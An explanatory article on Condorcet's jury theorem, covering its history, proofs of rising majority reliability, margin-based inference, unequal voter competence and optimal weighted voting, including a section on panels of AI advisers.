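# Condorcet's jury theorem: when a majority verdict grows more reliable with numbers

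## What does Condorcet's jury theorem say?

Condorcet's jury theorem is a mathematical result about groups that decide by majority vote. Roughly, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members do not tend to be wrong on the same questions, then a larger group will be right more often than a smaller one, and a very large group will almost always be right. The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and politician, published the reasoning in 1785 with courts and assemblies in mind. Political philosophers have since used it to argue for democracy, and economists and computer scientists use it to study how to combine fallible judgments.

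If each of three jurors has a probability of 0.6 of reaching the right verdict, whatever the other two do, then all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 0.432, because any one of the three may be the one who errs, and each of those cases has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The majority is right in both situations, so the jury reaches the right verdict with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single juror. With five jurors, each still independent and right with probability 0.6, the jury's probability rises to 0.683, and with twenty-five it rises to 0.846.

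### The conditions and the statement

The theorem concerns a group of *n* voters who choose between two alternatives. One alternative is correct, meaning that it is true, or better by some outside standard, regardless of what the group decides. Everyone votes for one alternative, and the one with more than half the votes wins. We assume *n* is odd, which rules out ties. This restriction matters little because, if a coin toss settles ties, a jury of four with the jurors above is right with probability 0.648, the same as the jury of three.

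A voter's competence, written *p*, is the probability that he or she picks the correct alternative. In his *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (English translation 2019), the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot illustrated such a probability with a register of a person's forecasts, which shows what share come true. If the person's forecasting ability stays the same, a long continuation of the register will show about the same share. The jury theorem requires every voter to have the same competence, and it must be greater than one half, the probability of picking correctly by tossing a coin.

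Independence means that knowing one voter is right does not change the probability that another is right. A secret ballot does not guarantee this, because jurors who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake if a lying witness fools them all.

One more term completes the list. Majority reliability is the probability that more than half of the group is correct. The theorem then runs as follows:

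> If voters are independent and each has the same probability *p* greater than one half of being correct, then the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), *Rᵢ* is the event that voter *i* is correct and *Majₙ* the event that more than half of *R₁*, …, *Rₙ* occur. The theorem states that P(*Majₙ*) increases over odd *n* and converges to 1. (If *p* is already 1 there is of course no room for an increase.)

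Taken at face value, the theorem implies that a committee should be as large as its budget allows. *More, better or different?* (2024) draws this conclusion but calls the conditions behind it "quite strict". One of its objections is that the theorem treats members' competence as fixed, although they may learn in the time that usually passes between the committee's formation and its vote.

### Two conclusions

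According to the theorem, a larger group is more reliable, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) also lists the result that a majority is more accurate than a single voter, but this follows from the first claim, since a single voter is a group of one.

The theorem's claim that the majority verdict approaches certainty as the group grows follows directly from the law of large numbers, the principle that the share of successes in a long run of independent trials settles near the probability of success. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, then about 60% of a huge electorate will be right, which is a majority. Mathematicians already knew this law in Condorcet's day, so *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) treats the steady rise in reliability as the new part of his result. Proving that rise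 takes a separate argument about how two extra voters can change the verdict.

For real groups, the steady rise in reliability is much easier to believe than the infallibility of huge groups. A jury of ten million people whose only evidence is one skilful forgery will not discover the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such infallibility an untenable hypothesis and suggests, rightly it seems, that a theorem implying it might count as an argument against its own premises.

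Some later theorems preserve only one of Condorcet's two conclusions, that reliability rises steadily with group size and that it approaches certainty. If voters differ in competence but their average stays at least a fixed margin above one half, reliability still approaches certainty but can fall along the way. For example, a judge with competence 0.9 who takes on two colleagues at 0.6 forms a panel that is right with probability only 0.792. In 2013 the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved that reliability can rise steadily without approaching certainty. Their theorem allows for cases in which the evidence misleads everybody, so long as cases in which it helps outweigh them. Reliability then climbs towards a ceiling below 1, which depends on how often the evidence points the right way.

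### When voters are worse than a coin

If each juror's competence is 0.4 instead of 0.6, each juror picks the wrong verdict with probability 0.6, and the same calculation now gives the probability that the majority is wrong. A jury of three is right with probability 0.352, a jury of twenty-five with probability 0.154, and an enormous jury almost never, so the best size for such a group is one. *Decades of Jurimetrics* (2020) notes that when competence is exactly one half, the number of voters makes no difference.

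Adding voters magnifies whatever tendency they already have, so the theorem by itself doesn't support large groups over small ones. Anyone who uses it to defend majority rule has to show separately that the voters do better than chance on the question at hand. The vote counts can't show this, because twenty-five jurors who each have a 0.4 probability of being right split 15 to 10, or 20 to 5, exactly as often as twenty-five jurors with a 0.6 probability.

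A juror can err by convicting an innocent person or by acquitting a guilty one, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* points out that Condorcet tacitly took the two errors to be equally likely. Suppose instead that jurors judge 90% of guilty defendants correctly but only 40% of innocent ones. If half of all defendants are guilty, each juror is right 65% of the time. A very large jury of such people, each judging separately, would convict nearly every guilty defendant and, by the mirror result, nearly every innocent one too. It would be right in about half of its trials, less often than any one of its members. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires independent verdicts. The jurors' verdicts are not independent here because their mistakes are concentrated among the innocent defendants.

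### What makes an answer correct?

The theorem assumes that one alternative is correct and that the vote does not make it so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct answer must not depend on the process, including who belongs to the group, how many members it has, what they say to one another and how their votes are counted.

The theorem requires a question whose correct answer does not depend on the vote. Guilt and diagnosis qualify, since the defendant either took the money or did not, and the patient either has the virus or does not. So do most forecasts, even though nobody can check them on the day of the vote. The average surface temperature of the Earth in 2100, for example, does not depend on how climate scientists vote today. But a vote on a forecast can sometimes affect the outcome. If a panel of well-known financiers votes that a certain bank will fail,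 depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and the vote will have helped cause the failure. Other votes do not meet the requirement because the voters' preferences determine the answer. If friends vote on where to eat, and "the best restaurant" just means the one most of them want, a sincere majority cannot be mistaken.

People disagree about whether the theorem applies to politics and morals. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) sets out the parallel with juries that arguments for democracy rely on: in an ideal democracy, schools and newspapers inform voters much as lawyers inform jurors, and each voter has a better than even chance of choosing the best politicians and policies. The parallel assumes that there are best policies to choose. Whether a parliament should spend more on health depends partly on the facts about what the money would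 do. It also depends on what the society ought to value, and critics doubt that there are any facts about that for a majority to find.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to these critics that the theorem does not require moral truths independent of all human opinion. If a society constructs its own moral standards, its shared standard of fairness can still serve as the measure of a correct decision, provided the society arrived at that standard before the vote. This reply works where a society has settled what it counts as fair, but many of the votes people care most about take place where that is still unsettled.

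Political questions are often vague. In a presidential election, voters might be judging which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Two voters who interpret the question differently can both answer it correctly and still vote for opposing candidates. The theorem applies to such an election only after someone has specified which question the voters are answering.

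### Condorcet's *Essai* and its readers

Condorcet set out his argument in a 1785 book that scholars usually call the *Essai*, titled in English *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. He was then secretary of the Academy of Sciences in Paris. The historian Lorraine Daston describes a man who wanted to join his mathematics to his liberal politics, and who applied probability to insurance and the design of tribunals as well as to voting. In the *Essai* he looked for the conditions under which the majority decision of an assembly or a court carries an adequate guarantee of truth. The voting theorist Arnold Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, counts 191 pages of preliminary discourse and 304 of mainly mathematical argument, and places the book among the most cited and least read works in its field.

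Condorcet put less weight on the number of voters than the theorem's fame might suggest. Urken reports that he repeatedly ranks the enlightenment of the voters, his term for competence, above every other feature of a voting system. He grants that one enlightened leader may decide as well as a group of wise ones, or better. He also links competence to political obligation, holding that it is rational for me to accept the authority of the state only if the community's judgment is more likely to be correct than my own. A long part of the *Essai* goes beyond his simplest model to consider voters who differ in competence, whose competence changes from one question to the next, who influence one another, or who vote in bad faith. It also discusses the practice of counting the votes of relatives as a single vote, a rough correction for people who tend to think alike.

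Pierre-Simon Laplace, the leading French authority on probability in the next generation, applied this reasoning to large assemblies that know little about their subject. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he considers questions that call for delicate judgment, or on which the truth contradicts established prejudice, so that each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. He concludes that the majority will then probably be wrong, and that this risk grows with the size of the assembly. He recommended giving assemblies only questions that most people can understand, and spreading information widely. Condorcet also drafted a comprehensive plan for state education during the Revolution and looked to public schooling to bring about mass enlightenment, according to the *Editors' Introduction* to an English translation of his late writings.

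After Condorcet died in prison in 1794, his theorem was largely forgotten, although mathematicians kept working on the problem. In his *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements* (1837; English translation 2019), Siméon Denis Poisson credits Condorcet with the first attempt to determine the probability that a majority decision is right. He objects to Laplace's formula for the risk of a wrongful verdict because it depends only on the number of judges and the size of the majority, not on how well the judges know the case. Francis Galton did not invoke a jury theorem when he found in 1906 that a crowd's middle guess at the weight of an ox was very accurate.

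The economist Duncan Black brought Condorcet's work back to notice in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), but he was unenthusiastic about the jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dismissed the idea that elections have a standard of correctness independent of the vote. This objection doesn't apply to verdicts or diagnoses. In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough of one another. His objection applies to any group whose members draw on the same sources, and mathematics can't answer it because it concerns how people actually form their opinions. Brian Barry, writing in 1965, was perhaps the first political theorist of the twentieth century to argue that the theorem mattered for democracy.

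The name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" seems to come from the political scientist Bernard Grofman, who used it in a short comment in 1975. In 1983 he, Guillermo Owen and Scott Feld published a fuller formal treatment, "Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth". Condorcet's own text does not follow the conventions of modern mathematics, and later writers mostly attack and defend the theorem as restated in works like these.

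## Why does a larger majority do better, and how quickly?

Both halves of the theorem have short proofs in modern notation. Two extra voters can change the verdict only when the existing majority is a single vote, and they are then more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. The same algebra shows how fast reliability grows, which depends heavily on how far competence exceeds one half.

### The formula

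Take *n* voters, each right with probability *p* independently of the others. The probability that a particular set of *h* voters is right and everyone else is wrong is *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *h*). There are usually many sets of that size. Mathematicians write C(*n*, *h*) for the number of ways to choose *h* people out of *n*, so C(3, 2) = 3, one for each juror who might be the odd one out. Majority reliability adds up these probabilities for every *h* that makes a majority:

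> P(*Majₙ*) = sum of C(*n*, *h*) × *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *h*), for *h* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

This is the binomial formula, which gave the earlier figures for three, five and twenty-five jurors. It doesn't make the rise in reliability obvious, because a larger group has more possible majorities but each is less probable.

### Adding two voters

A proof can avoid this problem by examining what changes when two people join, instead of working with the sum directly. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* proves the rise this way. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) do the same in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. They wrote their proof because they could find no compact one in print.

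When two voters join an odd number *n* of voters, they can change the majority verdict only if one side leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. They cannot overturn a lead of three votes or more.

Suppose first that the original group is wrong by one vote. The probability of this is C(*n*, (*n*+1)/2) × *p*^((*n*−1)/2) × (1 − *p*)^((*n*+1)/2). The newcomers rescue the verdict if both are right, which has probability *p*². Multiplying the two gives the probability of a rescue:

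> *p* × C(*n*, (*n*+1)/2) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^((*n*+1)/2)

Now suppose that the original group is right by one vote. The newcomers spoil the verdict if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The same multiplication gives an expression that differs only in its first factor, which is now 1 − *p*. Subtracting the spoiled verdicts from the rescued ones leaves the net gain from the two extra voters:

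> gain = (2*p* − 1) × C(*n*, (*n*+1)/2) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^((*n*+1)/2)

When *p* lies between one half and 1, every factor is positive, so each new pair of voters raises the majority's reliability, which proves the first half of the theorem. When *p* is below one half, the first factor is negative and each new pair lowers reliability.

At *p* = 0.6, going from one voter to three raises reliability by 0.2 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.048, from 0.600 to 0.648. Going from three to five raises it by 0.2 × 3 × 0.24² = 0.035, to 0.683. Listing the cases earlier gave the same figures.

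The gains from adding two voters at a time keep shrinking, because each equals the previous gain multiplied by 4*p*(1 − *p*) and by a fraction slightly below 1, and 4*p*(1 − *p*) is less than 1 unless *p* is one half. At *p* = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds almost five percentage points, while going from 99 to 101 adds about a tenth of a point.

### Why the limit is 1

The second half of the theorem rests on the law of large numbers, as noted earlier, and the details take only a few lines. The share of correct votes has an average value of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so it strays less from *p* as the group grows. For the majority to be wrong, the share must fall below *p* by more than *p* − ½. Chebyshev's inequality, the usual route to the law of large numbers, says that the probability of straying by a given distance is at most the variance divided by the square of that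 distance. The probability of a wrong majority is therefore at most

> *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n*(*p* − ½)²]

At *p* = 0.6 this bound is 24/*n*. For a jury of twelve it equals 2, which is no help because no probability exceeds 1, but it falls to zero as *n* grows, which is enough for the proof. Shteingart and colleagues also reach the limit by adding up all the gains from successive pairs of voters. The total is exactly 1 − *p*, the difference between certainty and a single voter's probability of being right.

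Chebyshev's inequality greatly overstates the risk in large groups. A better bound comes from a simple count. Write down who was right and who was wrong in some vote that the majority got wrong. Since at least half the voters erred, and each is more likely to be right than to err, the probability of that exact record is at most [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*n*/2). There are only 2^*n* possible records altogether, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most 2^*n* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*n*/2), which is the same as [4*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*n*/2). And because 4*p*(1 − *p*) equals 1 − 4(*p* − ½)², and 1 − *x* never exceeds e^(−*x*), it follows that

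> P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²)

This is Hoeffding's bound, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. It shows that for 1,001 voters at *p* = 0.6, the risk of error is at most about two in a billion, compared with the 2.4% limit from Chebyshev's inequality.

The square in the exponent matters most in practice, because halving voters' advantage over a coin toss quadruples the number of voters the bound requires for the same assurance. Voters with competence 0.51 have a tenth of the advantage of voters with competence 0.6, so the bound requires a hundred times as many.

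### How slow is slow?

The binomial formula gives these exact reliabilities:

| Voters | *p* = 0.51 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.753 | 0.922 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.979 | 0.99999 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | above 0.999999 | above 0.999999 |

With competence 0.51, a majority vote among 1,001 people is right about 74% of the time. Eleven voters with competence 0.6 do slightly better, and three voters with competence 0.7 are right 78.4% of the time. With competence 0.51, it would take roughly 6,800 voters for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

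Chance can outweigh a small advantage. Among 1,001 voters who each have a 0.51 probability of being right, the correct side leads by 20 votes on average, but chance typically moves the lead by about 32 votes in either direction. At 0.6, the average lead is 200 votes and the chance movement is still about 32 votes. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the chance movement grows only with the square root of that number, so the average lead eventually becomes larger. At 0.51, this takes about 2,500 voters.

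Under the theorem's assumptions, an electorate of millions is almost certainly right if its voters are "better than random". In a court or committee, which is much smaller, raising each member's chance of being right from 0.51 to 0.6 improves the majority's reliability far more than adding as many members as the institution could seat.

### What the margin tells an observer

Majority reliability is the probability, before a vote, that the majority will be right. After the count, the probability that this particular majority is right depends on its margin, because a narrow win is weaker evidence than a wide one.

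Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the two alternatives, and *h* voters choose one of them while *k* choose the other. If the majority is right, the probability of exactly these votes is *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^*k*. If it is wrong, the two exponents change places. Dividing one by the other, each minority vote cancels a majority vote, and only the margin *h* − *k* is left:

> odds that the majority is right = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*h* − *k*)

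A vote of 8 to 6 is therefore exactly as strong evidence as a vote of 2 to 0. At *p* = 0.7, the odds that the majority is right are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in both cases. Since the odds favour the majority whatever its margin, no other way of deciding from these votes would be right more often.

Condorcet knew this rule, and in most of his later work he described majorities by their margin rather than by a proportion such as two thirds. The philosopher Christian List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a unanimous jury of twelve with a jury of 1,000 that divides 507 to 493. Under the theorem's assumptions, the larger jury deserves slightly more trust because its margin is 14 rather than 12, although most people would trust the unanimous jury more.

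List also considers observers who don't start with even odds. They multiply their starting odds by the odds from the votes. An observer who starts with even odds and gives each juror a 0.6 chance of being right needs a margin of 12 votes to be 99% sure of guilt. If the prior probability of guilt is only one in a thousand, the observer needs a margin of 29. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, but 315 votes out of 600 would be enough. Owen, Grofman and Feld list even prior odds among the theorem's assumptions. The proof above doesn't need this assumption because it gives each voter the same probability of being right whichever alternative is correct.

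This is a problem for rules that require a fixed proportion of the votes. In the German Bundestag, a two-thirds rule meant a margin of 134 votes when the chamber had 402 members in 1949, and 224 when it had 672 in 1994. If the aim is only to avoid mistaken decisions, nothing in the theorem justifies the larger margin. A fixed proportion can even cause mistakes. If jurors are right with probability 0.6 and a conviction takes two thirds of the votes, a very large jury will acquit almost every guilty defendant, because only about 60% of its members will vote to convict. Such rules can still make sense as a way to protect minorities.

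List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, asked what would have to be true for 10 votes out of 12 to be as persuasive as 100 out of 120, as intuition suggests. Jurors' competence would have to fall in one particular way as the group grows. Jurors who are right with probability 0.6 in a group of 12 would have to drop to about 0.51 in a group of 120. People might well pay less attention when they are one of many, but nothing suggests that their competence would follow that exact curve. If it did, the majority's reliability would no longer approach certainty.

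The margin rule also requires voters to be equally good at recognising both alternatives. Suppose jurors vote to convict 90% of guilty defendants and to acquit 60% of innocent ones. A 2–0 vote to convict then favours guilt by about 5 to 1, but a 7–5 vote to convict, with the same margin, favours innocence by about 27 to 1. This is because five of twelve jurors would rarely vote to acquit a guilty defendant.

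### 550 votes to 450

In large groups the margin rule gives results that are hard to believe. If a thousand voters with competence 0.55 divide 550 to 450, the expected split, the margin is 100, and (0.55/0.45)^100 is about 500 million. Under the rule, an observer who started with even odds should accept a bet at 500 million to one that the majority is right. Almost everyone would refuse that bet after a 55% vote, and they would be right to do so.

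The arithmetic is correct, so the fault must lie in the assumptions. One of them is that the observer knows the voters' competence. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out that if a large electorate divides 60 to 40, its average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40. In the same way, a vote of 550 to 450 rules out a competence of 0.7, because a thousand independent voters that competent would almost never split so closely. But it fits 0.55 and 0.45 equally well, and as with the twenty-five jurors earlier, we can't tell from the count which is right. To get odds of 500 million to one, the observer must rule out 0.45 beforehand, with more confidence than any amount of experience with real voters could justify.

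Even a small chance that something misleads all the voters at once is enough to bring the figure down. Suppose these voters are each right with probability 0.55 on most questions, but on one question in a thousand something misleads them all, perhaps a forged document, and the probability falls to 0.45. Their average competence barely changes, from 0.55 to 0.5499. But a vote of 550 to 450 now gives odds of only about 999 to 1 that the majority is right, because almost all wrong majorities of that size occur on the misleading questions. A vote of 5,500 to 4,500 also gives odds of about 999 to 1. For a group of two, the chance of being misled makes almost no difference, since two votes to none gave odds of only 1.5 to 1 without it.

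The independence assumption fails here. The margin rule treats each of the hundred surplus votes as independent evidence, but votes that share a source of error are not independent, and the larger the group, the more the answer depends on that shared error. The theorem's assumptions can be slightly false without much harm when there are two or three voters, but they have to be almost exactly true when there are a thousand.

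### Good panels often look divided

Even if the assumptions hold perfectly, people who consult a large group may still find it unconvincing, because it almost always contains some dissent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often this happens. They consider a person who asks several AI systems the same yes-or-no question and sees all the answers, although the mathematics applies equally to doctors or jurors. They call a panel visibly split if at least two advisers back each answer, since a single dissenter might just have made a mistake.

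If 20 independent advisers are each right with probability 0.9, all 20 are right about 12% of the time, and exactly one is wrong about 27% of the time. At least two are wrong on the other 61% of questions, but across all questions the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. With more advisers, such splits become more common and the majority becomes more reliable.

Sasahara and colleagues compare how quickly the two probabilities approach 1. Which one is faster depends on whether competence, *p*, is above or below 0.8. When a large panel does not look split, nearly always all or all but one of its advisers are right, and the probability of that shrinks by a factor of roughly *p* with each adviser added. The probability of a wrong majority shrinks by a factor of roughly √(4*p*(1 − *p*)), as in the bound derived above. The two factors are equal when *p*² = 4*p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies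 to *p* = 4(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.8.

At competence 0.9, the factors are 0.9 for near-unanimity and 0.6 for error, so the chance of error falls much faster. At 0.8 or above, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split at every panel size. Below 0.8, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. If a coin toss settles ties, a split first becomes at least as likely with 6 advisers at competence 0.6, with 14 at 0.7 and with 32 at 0.75. The 0.8 boundary would be the same if a single dissenter counted as a split.

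Adding advisers still improves the majority verdict beyond this boundary, where the two probabilities cross, because a panel can be both split and right, and usually is. Sasahara and colleagues suggest using the crossing as a guide to the panel sizes at which designers might test different ways of presenting disagreement, but they have no data yet on how users respond.

A user should look at how large a split is, not just whether there is one. With 14 advisers who are each right with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes. If the count is then 8 to 6, the probability falls to 0.845, so the user is justified in being somewhat less confident.

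In all these figures, *p* is the probability of being right on the question at hand. An adviser's average score over many questions can be a poor substitute. Sasahara and colleagues compare 14 advisers whose *p* is 0.7 on every question with 14 whose *p* is 0.89 on half the questions and 0.51 on the rest. Both panels average 0.7, but the first panel's majority is right 94% of the time and the second's only 76%.

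## How good must the voters be?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that every voter is equally competent, which is not true of any real jury or committee. If voters are independent but each voter *i* has their own competence, *pᵢ*, the majority's reliability can still approach certainty as the group grows, although it may fall at times.

### An average above one half

The proof from Chebyshev's inequality barely changes. Let *p̄* be the voters' average competence. The share of correct votes now has mean *p̄*, and its variance is at most *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*, because for a given average, differences between voters can only reduce the variance. The earlier bound on the probability of a wrong majority therefore holds with *p̄* in place of *p*. If *p̄* stays above one half by at least some fixed amount, however small, the bound falls to zero as the group grows. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization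 of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) gives a different proof of this result, and the statistician Philip Boland published a version of it in the same year.

A reliable electorate can therefore contain many people who are right less than half the time. If 60% of voters have competence 0.7 and the other 40% have competence 0.3, the average is 0.54, and the majority in a large enough electorate is almost certainly right. In an extreme case, which political scientists call the "miracle of aggregation", a few voters know the answer, everyone else guesses, and the guesses roughly cancel out. If 50 of 1,001 voters know the answer and the other 951 guess at random, the majority is right about 95% of the time.

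In a small group, an average competence above one half does not guarantee that the majority will be right more often than wrong. Owen and colleagues describe a trio with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28, which average 0.52. Its majority is right with probability only 0.4816, because the infallible member needs the support of at least one of the others. If the average is exactly one half, the reliability of even an enormous group can lie anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61, depending on how competence is distributed among its members. The upper figure is approached when a bare majority of the *n* members share all the competence equally and the rest are always wrong. Each competent member is then right with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), but the verdict is right only if all (*n* + 1)/2 of them are, and the probability of that approaches e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, as *n* grows.

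Unequal competence can also help. Three jurors who are each right with probability 0.7 form a majority that is right with probability 0.784, whereas jurors at 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same average but form a majority that is always right. As *More, better or different?* points out, a group with unequal members and the same average must contain some members who are better than that average, and the gain comes from them rather than from diversity.

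### How small can the advantage be?

Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found the exact condition for the limit. It again sets the voters' average lead against chance. The expected surplus of correct votes over half the total is *n*(*p̄* − ½), and it must outgrow the chance movement, which is of the order of √*n*. Majority reliability therefore approaches 1 exactly when

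> (*p̄* − ½) × √*n* → ∞

This form of the condition assumes that some fixed share of the voters are neither almost always right nor almost always wrong, which seems likely to hold for any real electorate. The general version divides the surplus by the square root of the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) and has one exception, for groups in which more than half the members are always right.

Average competence can fall towards ½ as the group grows, provided it falls slowly enough. Suppose voter number *i* has competence ½ + ½ × *i*^(−1/4). The 16th voter then has competence 0.75, the 10,000th has 0.55, and later voters approach ½. The sum of the voters' margins above ½ still grows in proportion to *n*^(3/4), which is faster than √*n*, so the majority's reliability approaches 1.

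The borderline case is a group of *n* in which everyone has competence ½ + *c*/√*n*. The expected surplus is *c*√*n*, and the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is close to √*n*/2, so the surplus is always about 2*c* standard deviations. By the central limit theorem, the number of correct votes in a large group follows a bell curve, and therefore

> majority reliability → Φ(2*c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point *x* standard deviations above its mean. At *c* = 0.5 the limit is Φ(1), or 0.84. Groups that fit this pattern include 25 voters who are each right with probability 0.6, 2,500 voters at 0.51, and 250,000 at 0.501. The majority is right about 84% of the time in each group, even though the largest is 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

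According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members may become less competent as a group grows, because a very large body deliberates badly and its members feel less responsible for the result. A moderate loss needn't matter, since the gain from pooling votes can exceed it. But if each member's advantage over a coin toss shrinks faster than 1/√*n* in a group of *n*, the majority's reliability falls back towards that of a coin toss. This would happen on List's curve of falling competence, where the advantage shrinks roughly as 1/*n*.

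*Stay away from fair coins* (Paroush 1998) shows that a majority's reliability need not approach 1 as voters are added, even if every voter is better than a coin. Suppose an expert with competence 0.9 is joined by newcomers who all beat a coin, but by amounts that shrink quickly from one to the next. The newcomers' votes are nearly random, and as more of them join, the majority's reliability can fall to one half in the limit. Adding just a hundred people who toss coins would reduce it from 0.9 to 0.53. If every voter's competence is at least some fixed value above one half, such as 0.51, reliability again approaches 1.

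### When newcomers make things worse

Even when every voter's probability of being right stays above a floor higher than one half, adding voters can make the majority less reliable. In the earlier example, a judge at 0.9 takes on two colleagues at 0.6. The colleagues correct the verdict if the judge is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036. They overturn a correct verdict if the judge is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.144. The difference of 0.108 accounts for the fall from 0.9 to 0.792. Two more colleagues at 0.6 lower reliability to 0.786. After that it recovers, as the limit theorem requires, but the judge needs 32 such colleagues before the majority is more reliable than the judge was alone.

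The same comparison works for any judge with competence *p* and any two colleagues with competences *a* and *b*. The colleagues help exactly when (1 − *p*)*ab* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), or, rearranged, when

> [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] > *p*/(1 − *p*)

Each fraction is a person's odds of being right. The judge's odds are 9 to 1, while the colleagues' odds multiply to only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Two colleagues who were each right with probability 0.75 would have odds of 3 to 1, and because 3 × 3 = 9 equals the judge's odds, adding them would leave reliability unchanged.

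A newcomer who is better than the typical member can still make a group's majority less reliable. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, consider a group with competences 1, 0.5 and 0.5, whose majority is right 75% of the time. Adding a fourth member at 0.6, who is better than two of the three, lowers this to 72.5% if a coin toss settles ties. If everyone is right at least half the time, a newcomer who is more reliable than the group's majority always improves it. That standard is demanding, since a majority of decent voters is usually more reliable than any one of them.

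### Giving better voters more votes

The judge's panel becomes less reliable because it counts three unequal votes equally. We can work out how it should count them from the odds, as with the margin rule. Suppose an observer starts with even odds and knows every voter's competence, and suppose each voter is equally good at recognising either alternative. A vote from voter *i* then multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen alternative by *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each voter has a weight of

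> *wᵢ* = log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*))

and the alternative with the greater total weight is the more likely to be correct. A group that always chooses this alternative makes the best possible use of every pattern of votes, so no other rule can be more reliable. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, arrived at it too.

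| Competence | Odds of being right | Weight (natural log) | Voters at 0.6 needed to outweigh this voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 12 |

Six voters who are each right with probability 0.6 outweigh one who is right with probability 0.9, but only if all six agree. Each of the six has odds of 1.5 of being right, and the stronger voter has odds of 9. Multiplying the odds gives about 11.4 for six voters but only about 7.6 for five. The best rule for these seven is therefore to follow the stronger voter unless all six others disagree. That rarely happens, so the rule raises reliability only from 0.9 to 0.901, but giving all seven equal votes would lower it to 0.793.

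Weaker voters are more useful when the experts might disagree. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives the example of a group in which two experts are each right 90% of the time and three other members are each right 60% of the time. An equal vote among all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than relying on one expert, but a suitably weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under the weighted vote, the experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The weights needn't be exact, because any weights that produce the same decisions do equally well.

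In terms of weights, the condition for adding the judge's two colleagues is simply that their weights add up to more than the judge's. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extend this to larger groups in *Are Two Better than One?*, where two new members improve a simple majority vote if their combined weight exceeds that of each existing member.

Someone with competence 0.5 has weight zero, and someone below 0.5 has a negative weight. In principle, the group should count such a person's vote for the other side, since an adviser who is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time. Romaniega Sancho doubts that voters would accept this or reverse their own votes. They would first have to recognise that they were less accurate than a coin toss, and experiments on confidence generally find that people overestimate how often they are right.

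### A few good voters or many mediocre ones?

Weighted votes are unusual outside company shareholdings, so an institution mostly chooses how many people to appoint and how good they must be. If all existing members have the same competence *p*, the group is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to be right by one vote as to be wrong by one vote. By the rescue-and-spoil calculation, two newcomers therefore help if the product of their odds of being right exceeds the odds of a single existing member. For a committee of any odd size whose members are at 0.6, two equally competent newcomers help if they are above about 0.55. Two at 0.56 make the committee more reliable even though they lower its average competence, while two at 0.54 make it less reliable.

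This rule is fairly generous, which explains why the best group often includes members below its average. *Aggregating information by voting* similarly finds that, in a model of elections where people may abstain, the least expert voter at the best level of turnout may know less than the average citizen.

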